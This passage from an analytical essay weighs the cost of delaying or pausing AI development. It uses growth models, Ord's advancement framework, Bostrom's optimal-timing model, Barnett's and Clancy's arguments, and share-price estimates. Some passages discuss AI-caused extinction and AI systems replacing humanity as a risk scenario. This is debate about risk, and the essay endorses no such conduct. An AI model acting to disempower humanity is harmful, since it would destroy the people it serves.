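|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
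| 10–20 | 50.5 | 43.1 | 30.7 |
| 20–30 | 98.2 | 52.2 | 32.8 |
| 30–40 | 99.97 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 40–50 | 100.0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| All years | | 99 | 66 |

Hardly anyone would notice the delay in the first ten years. In year 20, the delayed economy produces 40.7 instead of 50.5, almost a fifth less. By year 40 the difference is 0.02 percent, and after that the two economies are practically identical.

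The loss is temporary but still very large compared with today's economy, because the gap is widest when output is rising each year by almost ten times today's level. The loss looks much smaller compared with the economy at its ceiling, where it equals about eight months of output. It would also look smaller if we measured it in utility, because people in year 20 would already be very rich.

The steepness of the curve hardly affects the cost of the delay. If the entire increase arrived overnight in year 20, the cost would be 65.7 instead of 65.9. Moving the midpoint has a much larger effect. The cost falls to 44 if the midpoint is in year 40 and to 13 if it is in year 100.

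A ceiling thousands of years away is a different case. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky says a common reaction to his argument is, roughly, to ask him to call back in a few thousand years. Whether that reaction is reasonable when estimating the cost of a delay depends on the discount rate. Suppose the economy grows by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years and then stops. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a one-year delay costs about two years of present output, the same as if growth never stopped. If the discount rate equals the growth rate, the cost is about 160 years of present output, and at 1 percent it is more than 10^35 years. These last two costs are finite only because growth eventually stops.

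### A much lower ceiling

Most of the 66 years comes from assuming that output rises a hundredfold. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use technology companies' spending to infer a much smaller increase.

They estimate that five large companies had about $620 billion of AI capital before the boom, and that the same companies will invest $2,452 billion from 2024 through 2027. A quarter of the stock wears out each year, so some of that investment only replaces old equipment. The rest would make the stock about 2.7 times as large. In their model, companies want capital in proportion to productivity, so this spending breaks even only if productivity in the AI sector has also risen by a factor of about 2.7.

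If the whole economy grew to 2.7 times its present size and then levelled off, a one-year delay would cost 1.7 years of present output before discounting. With the timing and discount rate from the worked example, it would cost 1.1 years.

Even that is too high, because the factor of 2.7 applies only to the AI sector, which made up about 3 percent of output before the boom. Making 3 percent of the economy 2.7 times as productive adds about 5 percent to total output, roughly what Wachter and Wachter find for 2030. With a ceiling of 1.05 times present output, a one-year delay loses at most 5 percent of a year's output at the present level, or about 18 days' worth.

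Wachter and Wachter don't treat 5 percent as a ceiling, however. In their most optimistic scenario, two more jumps of the same size arrive by 2030 and add 58 percentage points to growth. If output levelled off there, a one-year delay would cost up to seven months of present output. They also estimate a 4 percent chance of another jump in every year after 2030. But the spending only reflects what companies believe about AI, and they acknowledge that it could be a bubble. In that case, even the figure of 18 days might be too high.

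## How the end of the future changes the answer

The undiscounted cost of a delay, d × (K − y0), came from adding up output on both paths until the same date. That makes sense if the future ends on that date no matter what people do. If the delay also postpones the end, the delayed path doesn't lose any output at the end, and the cost disappears.

### A proof in three pieces

Ord measures the future by the area under a curve of value over time, rather than a curve of output. This works with most theories of what makes the world good, as long as they let us assign value to particular dates and add it up. Judging the future by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives doesn't fit, for example. Ord calls moving the whole curve earlier an "advancement". A delay moves it later.

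To find the value of an advancement, Ord cuts the area into three pieces. The same method works for a delay of d years:

- A is the wait, which lasts d years at today's level of value, v0.
- B is the original path without its last d years.
- C is the last d years of the original path, when value is close to its final level, v1.

Without a delay, the world gets B + C. With a delay and a fixed end date, it gets A + B, because time runs out before C. The cost is therefore

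(B + C) − (A + B) = C − A ≈ (v1 − v0) × d

If the end date moves later too, the world gets A + B + C. It loses nothing and gains d extra years at today's level, worth v0 × d.

For example, take a future of three centuries in which the world is worth 100 a year in the first century, 300 in the second and 500 in the third:

| | Years at 100 | Years at 300 | Years at 500 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
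| No delay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90,000 |
| One-year delay, fixed end | 101 | 100 | 99 | 89,600 |
| One-year delay, moving end | 101 | 100 | 100 | 90,100 |

The delay subtracts 400 if the end of the future is fixed and adds 100 if the end moves. Neither number depends on how long the future lasts, so both would be the same if the last stage went on for a million years instead of a hundred.

When the end date is fixed, the cost of a delay depends on how good the world is at the end, not at its best. If a century of decline followed the good years, with each year worth 50, a delay would replace one of those years with a year worth 100 and leave the world slightly better off.

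### Fixed and moving end dates

Like the end of growth, the end of the future might have a fixed date or might move with the growth path. In the Forethought essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord counts the Sun burning out as a fixed end, and exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy as ends that would move. Ord doesn't try to settle which kind is more likely. He compares advancing progress when the end moves to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. You reach the best songs sooner, but you hear one song fewer. By the same comparison, a delay is like playing the first track twice.

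We don't need to know which kind of ending is more likely to see that a delay could be costly. If p is the probability that the end date is fixed, the expected cost is

p × (v1 − v0) × d − (1 − p) × v0 × d = (p × v1 − v0) × d

The expected loss from a delay is positive whenever p is greater than v0/v1. In the example, a 20 percent chance of a fixed end date is enough to cancel out the expected gain from an end date that moves. If the final level were a hundred times today's, a 1 percent chance would be enough, so someone could be nearly certain that the end date moves and still expect to lose from a delay.

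The kind of end date doesn't matter if the delayed world catches up before the end. To catch up after a one-year delay, it has to skip a year at some point, so it loses a year at whatever level it has reached by then. If it catches up during the second century, the net loss is 300 − 100 = 200.

### Delays and lasting slow-downs

Ord distinguishes an advancement from a speed-up, which makes all later progress faster. With a 1 percent speed-up, the world achieves in 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A lasting slow-down is the opposite of a speed-up.

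If progress in the example permanently took 1 percent longer, the first improvement would arrive one year late and the second two years late. With a fixed end, that would cost 200 + 400 = 600. With a moving end, the world would spend 1 percent longer at every level and gain 900. The general formula for the cost with a fixed end is

(v1 − average value) × the extra share of time × length of the future

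A slow-down can cost far more than a delay if the world keeps improving for a very long time, because its cost depends on the length of the future. If the path levels off, though, the cost stops rising once the last improvement has arrived. In the example, the cost is still 600 even if the last stage lasts a million years.

Ord doubts that many speed-ups are real. Making an inevitable breakthrough happen sooner only changes its date, so it is an advancement rather than a speed-up. People started farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably didn't speed up history for good. The Industrial Revolution is a harder case, because historians disagree about whether it would have happened at all if it hadn't started the way it did. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, so it may have been a real speed-up.

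The same argument applies to a slowdown of AI. Suppose AI would make all progress ten times faster, and a law holds it back for a year. If nobody ever develops it afterwards, the world loses the faster speed for good. Otherwise, the world loses about 0.9 years of fast progress, because the year of ordinary progress it made while waiting equals 0.1 years of fast progress. That loss is a delay, even though AI changes the speed of everything else. A slowdown would have to prevent AI progress indefinitely, or leave behind institutions that did, to count as a lasting slow-down in Ord's sense.

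### Astronomical waste

The argument that even a short delay is a great loss goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he pointed out that stars are already burning with nobody there to use their energy, so people lose some of that energy every year they take to spread through space.

Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which has roughly 10^13 stars. With technology that engineers had already outlined, each star could power computers that perform 10^42 operations a second. Simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second, so these stars could support 10^38 simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay prevents about 10^29 lives. Bostrom's more cautious estimate, which allows only ten billion biological humans around each star, is still more than ten trillion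 lives a second.

Bostrom argued that utilitarians who want as many good lives as possible should put safety first, even though these figures seem to call for the fastest possible technological progress. A delay loses a little of the future, while an existential catastrophe, which kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, loses nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is 10 million years. By Bostrom's reckoning, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

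Ord makes the same comparison for shorter futures. If humanity survives for a million years, about as long as a typical species lasts, and spends most of that time at a high plateau, then a year's delay matters about as much as a one-in-a-million change in the chance of surviving the near future. If a slowdown made AI even slightly safer, that benefit would easily outweigh a year's delay.

The comparison assumes that humanity will last a long time if it survives the next few decades. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts this because the belief that risk will fall sharply after a dangerous period lacks enough support. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.2 percent a year forever, humanity would last another 500 years on average. Cutting risk today by one percentage point would then be worth about five years at the plateau instead of 10 million.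 That would still justify a delay of a year or two, but not one of several decades.

Bostrom's ranking also assumes that creating more happy people is good in itself. Someone who cares only about people now alive has to weigh safety against the chance that those people will die during the delay. Bostrom took up this question again in 2026.

The number of lives lost per second is much less certain than the ranking. That number depends on the assumptions that starlight is the main source of energy and that people use the light as it arrives. Stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, according to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021). Dropping matter into a black hole turns 5.7 percent of its mass into light. If a future civilization could use energy like that, the starlight wasted before then would hardly matter.

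A civilization might even choose to wait before using its energy, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that the same energy could do a trillion times as much computing 500 billion years from now as it can today. Other researchers have questioned this strategy, and Ord warns that perhaps no hardware could work at such temperatures. But if the strategy is even partly right, the outcome depends on how much matter people can reach, and they lose almost nothing by using it a little later.

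### A ceiling that falls every year

The amount of matter we could reach depends on when we set out. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything to catch up with them, even at the speed of light. A ship or signal leaving now could reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. That limit, measured on today's scale, shrinks by about one light year every year.

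The volume within reach shrinks three times as fast in percentage terms as the radius, or by three parts in 16.5 billion a year. That is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. A figure of one part in 10 billion also circulates online, but it's too low by nearly half. About three of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach become permanently unreachable each year.

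| Delay before leaving | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own group would still be within reach. Slower ships can reach fewer galaxies, but waiting reduces that number by nearly the same percentage for any travel speed above about 2 percent of the speed of light.

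The ceiling therefore falls a little during a delay, even if the end of the future moves. The lower ceiling reduces value by the same percentage for the whole time spent there, so here the length of the future does matter. If that time is a million years, losing one part in 5 billion is equivalent to losing less than two hours at the ceiling. If it is 5 billion years, the loss is equivalent to a full year, about the same as the loss from a one-year delay with a fixed end. If people could live around long-burning stars for a trillion years, the loss would be equivalent to 200 years.

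Even 200 years is only one part in 5 billion of that future. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that losing whole galaxies every year does not call for a "grand strategy of haste", because the relative loss is so small. A year of waiting would be worth it if it raised the chance of surviving until departure by one part in 5 billion.

All of this assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the energy driving the expansion keeps a constant density. Measurements fit that model to within about 10 percent, but they don't rule out all the alternatives. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit on how many galaxies people could reach, in which case a delay wouldn't reduce the number. If the density of this energy rose over time, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms (the "Big Rip"), so everyone would face the same fixed end date.

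### Risk during the wait

A delay with a moving end looked harmless because the future ended on a known date. In reality, there is some chance of a catastrophe every year, and a delay can mean spending longer in a dangerous period. Let h be the yearly risk of extinction at today's level of technology, and V the expected value of the future. If a delay of d years leaves all later risks unchanged, the world gains d years at today's level but runs an extra risk of about h × d of losing everything else:

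cost ≈ d × (h × V − v0)

This is the earlier formula for short delays, with yearly risk in place of the discount rate. With V at 90,000 and v0 at 100, as in the example, a delay does harm if the yearly risk is above 1 in 900. At 0.2 percent a year, waiting one year loses 180 in expectation and gains 100, a net loss of 80.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop this into a general argument for faster progress. In their basic model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, so passing through each level faster means less time exposed to its dangers. They imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs again.

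How much this counts against an AI slowdown depends on where the risk comes from. If it comes from weapons and pathogens that already exist, and advanced AI would help protect people from them, each year of waiting is dangerous. If it comes from developing something new, waiting doesn't add to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner borrow the economist Charles Jones's comparison of this kind of risk to Russian roulette, where playing the same rounds a year later doesn't change the odds. They also cite evidence that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, so waiting adds very little risk from natural disasters.

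The basic result also requires every technology to speed up or slow down together, and AI slowdown proposals aim for the opposite. They hold back AI capabilities while safety research continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve with the calendar, whatever happens to the rest of technology. The yearly risk at time t is

A(t) / (1 + t)²

where A(t) is the level of dangerous technology. If A(t) grows with the square root of 1 + t, the chance of surviving forever is about 14 percent. Freezing A for one unit of time at the start and then letting it follow its original path raises that chance to about 17 percent, because the protection is further along when each danger arrives. If A grows faster than 1 + t, survival becomes impossible. The numbers are purely illustrative, but they show how a delay could reduce total risk even though it adds time at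 the current level of danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that sensible policy would usually strengthen the case for growth. Richer societies can afford to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise at first and then fall. Thorstad objected that an earlier version of this argument tied risk to consumption, when technology itself seems to be the main source of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) believe their newer model avoids this problem. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and could easily be high. This is an argument against permanently stopping all technological progress, but it doesn't settle whether a year or two of slower AI progress would raise or lower the risk.

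### Whether zero is the right discount rate

Ord counts every year equally, which not everyone accepts. In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a discussion on the Progress Forum, one reader's first reaction was that the argument seemed to assume a zero discount rate. Another comment was that many people who start from a zero rate would raise it slightly, because nobody knows how long humans will exist.

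Even a slightly higher rate can reverse the result for a moving end. These are the costs of a one-year delay in the three-century example, where a negative number is a gain:

| Discount rate | Fixed end | Moving end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | −100 |
| 0.1% | 345 | −26 |
| 1% | 100 | 75 |
| 2% | 30 | 29 |

A delay that also moves the end of the future later becomes a loss once the discount rate reaches about 0.15 percent. At 2 percent, whether the end moves makes almost no difference, because a year that far away counts for so little. If the last stage lasted a million years, a rate of about 0.00002 percent would be enough to turn the gain into a loss.

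Ord's point about impatience in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* applies here. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the delay counts as a loss of 75 even though the delayed world contains more value in total, because the extra year at the end is worth 500 to the people who live in it but only about 25 after discounting.

Discounting for the risk of extinction is easier to defend, but it partly assumes the answer. With a constant yearly rate, the chance of surviving to any given date is the same with or without a delay, so the rate assumes that a delay doesn't change when the future ends. That is reasonable for asteroids, but a delay would also change when dangers from new technology arrive, and a constant rate leaves that out.

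## The view that delay is a heavy loss to people now alive

The last two sections covered total output or well-being for the whole world, over a future that could last millions of years. Nobody alive today will see most of that future. A cure that arrives a year late still helps later patients, but it comes too late for the people who die of the disease during that year. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

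### A path cut short by death

Suppose someone will live for another H years, and that people's incomes rise in line with output. Without a delay, this person gets the first H years of the original path. With a delay of d years, they get d years at today's level and then only the first H − d years of the path. The rest comes after their death, so they lose

∫ y(t) dt from H − d to H, minus d × y0 ≈ d × (y(H) − y0)

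The earlier result for a future with a fixed end date also applies to a single life, with death as the end date. Society eventually reaches every level of income, but each person loses the last d years of the path they would have lived to see.

In the earlier worked example, AI raises output from 1 to 100, and half of the increase has arrived by year 20. This is what a one-year delay costs people with different amounts of time left, without discounting:

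| Years left to live | Loss, in years of present income |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 44.5 |
| 30 | 96.7 |
| 40 | 98.8 |

People with ten years left to live lose little from the delay, because most of the gains would have come too late for them. Those with 40 years left lose almost the full 99 years of income that the delay costs an economy with a ceiling.

Later generations lose less. Someone born during the transition loses about d times the rise in income over their lifetime, and someone born after output has levelled off loses nothing. If the population is constant, ages are evenly spread and everyone lives to 80, people now alive bear about three quarters of the total loss in this example. If the same rise came two centuries from now, they would bear almost none of the loss. So the view that delay badly hurts people now alive depends on AI's benefits arriving soon.

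### Barnett's case for speed

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, says the main reason to speed up AI is that it could bring better medicine and higher incomes to the billions of people alive today. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, would ask about the next billion years instead. Barnett replies that nobody can predict effects that far ahead, since experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years. He adds that almost nobody would accept a devastating war because of its calculated benefits a billion years later.

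The longtermist case for caution relies on extinction being far worse than delay, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste*. Barnett thinks this holds for an asteroid, which might leave a lifeless planet, but not for AI. AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build their own civilization and perhaps spread through space. That would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but it wouldn't leave the universe empty. Barnett therefore weighs those eight billion lives against the lives that AI could save. An AI capable of wiping out humanity could also develop extraordinary medicine, so anyone who takes the danger seriously should give the benefits the same consideration.

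Some people will reject the idea that a civilization of machines could replace ours without an astronomical loss, especially if the machines aren't conscious. Barnett expects advanced AIs to be conscious, but argues that people who don't would still have to show that a delay changes who ultimately controls the future, rather than just postponing a handover to AI. This is much like Christiano's argument about progress, applied to the safety benefits of a delay instead of its costs.

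Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. He says nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during those ten years. That figure looks too high. About 62 million people die each year, so about 620 million would die in ten years at the current rate, and AI couldn't have saved all of them.

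Both of his conclusions still hold with the lower figure. Ten percentage points of extinction risk are equivalent to 800 million deaths among people now alive, far more than the 62 million who die in a year, while one percentage point is equivalent to 80 million, far fewer than the 620 million who die in ten years. If we count only deaths, and assume that AI would have prevented all those that occur during the delay, a delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points for each year of waiting.

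Barnett doubts that a delay would lower the risk by that much. He thinks planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it, and that a pause would interrupt this process. Amodei and Lifland both think extra time would make AI safer, though Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. The death toll from a delay is much better established than the reduction in risk, but judging whether a delay is worthwhile requires estimates of both.

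### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to combine the death toll and the risk in one calculation. He takes a person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The patient can wait for a better surgeon but might die in the meantime.

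The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would cure aging and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as

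(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the cure for aging. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

A delay affects people very differently in this model than it does when their lifespans are fixed. Those who survive the wait still get their 1,400 years, plus another year of ordinary life. Those who die during it lose everything that AI would have given them. Before we allow for any danger from AI, the average loss in life expectancy is

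d × (1,400/40 − 1) = 34 years for each year of delay

Bostrom then lets the danger fall as safety research continues. If p is the risk of catastrophe at launch and r is the rate at which research reduces it, another year of waiting lowers the risk by about r × p. It also means that one person in 40 dies before the launch. At first the gain in safety may be larger, but it shrinks as the risk falls, and eventually it is no longer worth the deaths. The best moment to launch comes when

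p = (1/40 − 1/1,400) / (1/40 + r)

For example, suppose launching today would carry a 50 percent risk, and research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent each year. The best wait is then 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 19 percent. Waiting another year would lower it by about two more points, but the loss from deaths during that year would be about as large as the gain from the lower risk.

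If research is fast enough to cut the risk by 90 percent a year, the best wait in the model is less than two years. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, it is best to launch immediately, with a 50 percent risk. Long waits make sense only when the rate is between these extremes and the risk starts out high.

Discounting can make the best wait longer or shorter. (Bostrom's discount rate reflects only a preference for having good things sooner, since the model already counts the chance of dying.) These are the best waits in the 50 percent example, in years:

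| Quality of life after AI | No discounting | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 9.4 | 11.3 |
| Twice as good | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 | 4.1 |

If AI only makes life longer, nearly all of its benefits lie decades or centuries away. Discounting reduces their present value, so people have less reason to risk the years they already have. If AI also makes life much better, the benefits begin at launch, and an impatient person wants them sooner.

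Most people would probably refuse to bet their remaining years on a coin flip, even if winning more than doubled them. Bostrom allows for this by counting each additional year of life a little less than the one before. With a typical estimate of how quickly extra years lose value, the best wait in the second row rises from 6.7 years to about 8.4.

The ideal launch date also depends on a person's age. In the 50 percent example without discounting, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch after about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, including the old and the sick, would favor an earlier launch.

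Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a delay, at least in the early years. It gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. If ages were instead evenly spread and everyone died at 80, people would still have 40 years left on average, but only half as many would die in the first year. The best wait in the 50 percent example would then rise from 9.4 years to almost 14.

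Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful just after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest then, because researchers could study the system itself. About as many people would die during a year of delay before that point as after it, but the later delay would improve safety more. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full release. If people found another way to slow aging, he would accept much longer waits, since fewer people would die in the meantime.

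### Who counts, and who decides

Bostrom says that the model covers only one moral view and doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström finds this disclaimer too convenient in his reply to the paper, *Full speed ahead!*. He cares about future generations, whom the model leaves out completely. He also thinks most people would reject outright a long life that came with even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse. This is his guess rather than a survey result, but Bostrom offers no evidence that people would accept such a gamble either. Häggström thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take it, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

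Averaging over everyone creates a related problem. Bostrom notes that the risk in the model could also stand for the share of people who die at launch. The calculation then scores a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, with a very long life for the rest. In an online discussion of the paper, *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is "acceptable"*, one participant calls the second option plainly awful and asks why anyone would look for the best time to accept the first, which seems even worse. The objection is strongest against the simple choice between now and never, but it also applies to the later models, where launching at the best time can still carry a 20 or 30 percent risk.

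Even if these objections are right, the deaths during a delay still matter, and someone who cares about future generations can also care about the 62 million people who die each year. But if future people count at all, reducing extinction risk is worth more than in Bostrom's model, so the best delay is longer.

### A dollar price for a year of progress

Delay can be costly for people now alive even if AI never cures aging. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy estimates what a small, temporary increase in ordinary progress would be worth to Americans. If income per person grows by 2.1 percent for one year instead of the usual 2 percent, then returns to 2 percent, everyone remains 0.1 percent richer than they would have been.

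With income per person at about $90,000, that comes to $90 a year. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years. Multiplying $90 by 25 years and 340 million people gives $765 billion.

Health improves as well. US life expectancy has been rising by about 0.1 years per year, and Clancy assumes that 5 percent faster progress raises this gain by 5 percent too, which adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, of life per person. At $282,000 per year of life, the US health department's lowest value, those days are worth $1,410 per person, or $479 billion in total. Together, the two benefits are worth about $1.2 trillion.

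Clancy's simple estimate leaves out discounting, population change and people not yet born. His more detailed model, the basis of Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), includes all three and follows incomes for 300 years. With its standard settings, it also gives $1.2 trillion. The match is partly luck, since the simple estimate leaves out some things that would raise the total and others that would lower it. The simple estimate also depends on the value of a year of life, and would rise to $3.3 trillion with the health department's highest figure, $1.5 million.

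Other people have applied Clancy's estimate to AI pauses, though he doesn't mention AI himself. An extra 0.1 percentage points is a twentieth of a normal year's growth, or about 18 days of progress. If the value scales in proportion, losing a full year of progress would cost Americans 20 times as much, about $24 trillion. That is roughly nine months of US output, or about $70,000 per person.

Scaling up like this is reasonable for a 2 percent loss, because under steady growth a year's delay is the same as being about 2 percent poorer forever. The income part may even be too low, because Clancy keeps the yearly loss constant, but as income grows, 2 percent of it grows too. Under the formula for a limited lifetime, someone with 25 working years left loses about $57,000 in income from a frozen year, compared with $45,000 under Clancy's method.

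The argument is weak where it treats an AI pause like a frozen year, because most ordinary growth would continue during a pause. On Clancy's figures, each percentage point of growth lost for a year costs about $12 trillion. If AI currently adds half a point, pausing all of its contribution for a year would cost $6 trillion, compared with $24 trillion for a frozen year.

The forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI able to replace human workers would eventually drive nearly all growth, so stopping AI would be like stopping technology itself. It compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880. A commenter disagreed, expecting growth of more than 5 percent a year even if AI became no smarter after 2027, because companies would still be putting existing AI into robots. The post's author doubted this, partly because training robots also takes a lot of computing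 power, so limits on chips would slow robotics too. If the commenter is right, people would lose some growth during a pause but still get richer faster than they do now.

Clancy's estimate also applies to progress that nearly everyone shares. If most of AI's profits went to a few owners, the average loss from a delay would be a poor measure of what a typical person loses.

A price for delay leaves out the benefits of the extra time, but Clancy's own figures can be used to estimate how much added safety would justify it. At $282,000 per year of life, the average American's remaining 40 years are worth about $11 million, and those of all Americans together about $3,800 trillion. Lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point is then worth $38 trillion. A frozen year would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance by a little over 0.6 points, without counting foreigners or future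 generations.

### What a pause might do to share prices

A pause would hurt investors long before most other people. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, a May 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, estimated that a two-year pause would immediately cut the S&P 500 index of large US companies by about 28 percent. The blogger wanted to protect their own investments and predict how much political opposition a pause would face.

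In the scenario, an international agency restricts AI development from the start of 2028, spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI improves at a fifth of its normal speed. When the pause ends, new regulation holds progress to half what it would otherwise be. Investors in 2028 expect that without a pause, economic growth would reach 30 percent a year by 2040. The estimate also assumes that investors are mostly rational but briefly panic, and that share prices before the pause aren't inflated by a bubble.

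| | Immediate change | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor companies | −56% | −50% |
| Large cloud companies | −34% | −24% |
| Frontier AI labs | −69% | −64% |
| Companies outside AI | −12% | −1% |
| Whole index | −28% | −18% |

The immediate fall in the value of shares is $20 trillion, but this measures something different from Clancy's $24 trillion. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so they leave out most of the benefits to patients and customers and include profits that companies would merely have taken from one another. They also depend on interest rates, which the blogger expects to be about 7 percent in 2029 with a pause and 11 percent without any AI regulation.

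The numbers are rough. The immediate fall ranges from 19 to 36 percent, depending on how important AI is to growth and how much its value depends on training new models. The model's "implied" loss for AI companies is $840 trillion, more than twenty times their value in its own table, which suggests that the parts of the model are not very consistent with each other.

The estimate also isn't a pure time shift, because slower progress after the pause does lasting damage to revenue. Extending the pause from one year to four deepens the immediate fall only from 27.5 to 29.6 percent, so the length of the pause explains little of it. AI revenue is a little under two years behind the no-pause path in 2030, but more than five years behind by 2040. The model puts revenue in 2040 at $26 trillion, whereas a pure two-year shift would put it at about $101 trillion, the level the no-pause path reaches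 in 2038.

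## The view that the loss has no upper limit: hyperbolic growth shifted later

Most of the losses so far are large but finite, such as 99 years of present output for an economy approaching a ceiling, or about $24 trillion for a frozen year in the United States. On a hyperbolic path, output goes to infinity at a finite date. Someone who expected such growth might conclude that the loss from even a one-day delay would exceed any possible benefit. Whether this follows mathematically depends on how sharply growth accelerates and on what happens after that date, when the model no longer defines output.

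### Deriving the curve

Growth is hyperbolic when the yearly increase is proportional to output raised to a power above one:

dy/dt = a × y^(1+ε)

Here dy/dt is the speed at which output rises, a is a constant, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. The percentage growth rate is a × y^ε, so if ε is 1, it doubles every time output does.

The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow y^(−ε) instead of y. This number shrinks as output grows, and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. The chain rule of calculus shows that it falls at a constant rate:

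d(y^(−ε))/dt = −ε × y^(−ε−1) × a × y^(1+ε) = −aε

So y^(−ε) works like a countdown. It starts at y0^(−ε), drops by aε every year, and reaches zero after

T = 1 / (a × ε × y0^ε)

years. Converting back to output gives

y(t) = y0 × (1 − t/T)^(−1/ε)

The term a × y0^ε is the growth rate at the start, so T is 1 divided by the product of ε and the starting growth rate. For an economy that starts at 5 percent growth, T is 20 years if ε is 1, as in the earlier tables. T is 40 years if ε is 0.5, and 400 years if ε is 0.05.

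Robert Solow's *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994) uses a similar calculation to show how little acceleration is needed for output to become infinite. It imagines an economy in which 20 percent more capital produces slightly more than 21 percent more output, which might be too close to proportional returns to tell apart. If a country like France or Germany invested a tenth of its output every year, it would reach infinite output in about 200 years. To push the date a million years away, ε, the amount by which the exponent on capital exceeds 1, would have to be about 0.00001. Solow added that nobody should take such dates literally. He was showing that a growth model with exactly proportional returns to capital is fragile, because even slightly higher returns make output infinite in finite time.

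Aghion, Jones and Jones get the same kind of equation from a model of AI. Once AI does all research, and each discovery makes the next one easier, technology becomes infinite at a finite date. They call this a "Type II" growth explosion, and only this type can make the loss from a delay infinite within a set number of years. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises forever but output is finite at every date, so the gap left by a delay could become enormous but would also be finite.

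### What a freeze does to the singular date

Freezing growth for d years sets a to zero for that time. Growth then resumes from the same level of output. Because the equation depends on that level, not the date, output reaches infinity at T + d instead of T.

This is true for any value of ε and for a freeze that starts at any time before the singular date. Running at half speed for two years delays that date by one year, just as stopping for one year does, because the economy moves only one year along its original growth path in those two years.

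The physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, describe a singular date like this as "movable", because it depends on the starting level. Losing output therefore delays the date just as losing time does. If a disaster destroyed 4.8 percent of the economy at the start of the 20-year path, the singular date would move to year 21, as it would after a one-year freeze. (The level loss in the earlier comparison of growth paths didn't move the date, because it scaled the whole curve down without weakening the feedback.)

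### A one-year delay with 20 years to go

In the simplest case, ε is 1, T is 20 years, the delay is one year and present output is 1. Output after t years is 20/(20 − t) on the original path and, once the freeze ends, 20/(21 − t) on the delayed path.

To find the accumulated gap at any date, we can use the same step as for growth toward a ceiling. The delayed economy has spent one extra year at today's level, and has not yet had the latest year of the original path. The accumulated gap is therefore the output of that latest year minus 1:

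accumulated gap = 20 × ln((21 − t)/(20 − t)) − 1

| Years from the start | Original path | Delayed path | Gap at that date | Accumulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 19 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 19.9 | 200 | 18 | 182 | 47 |
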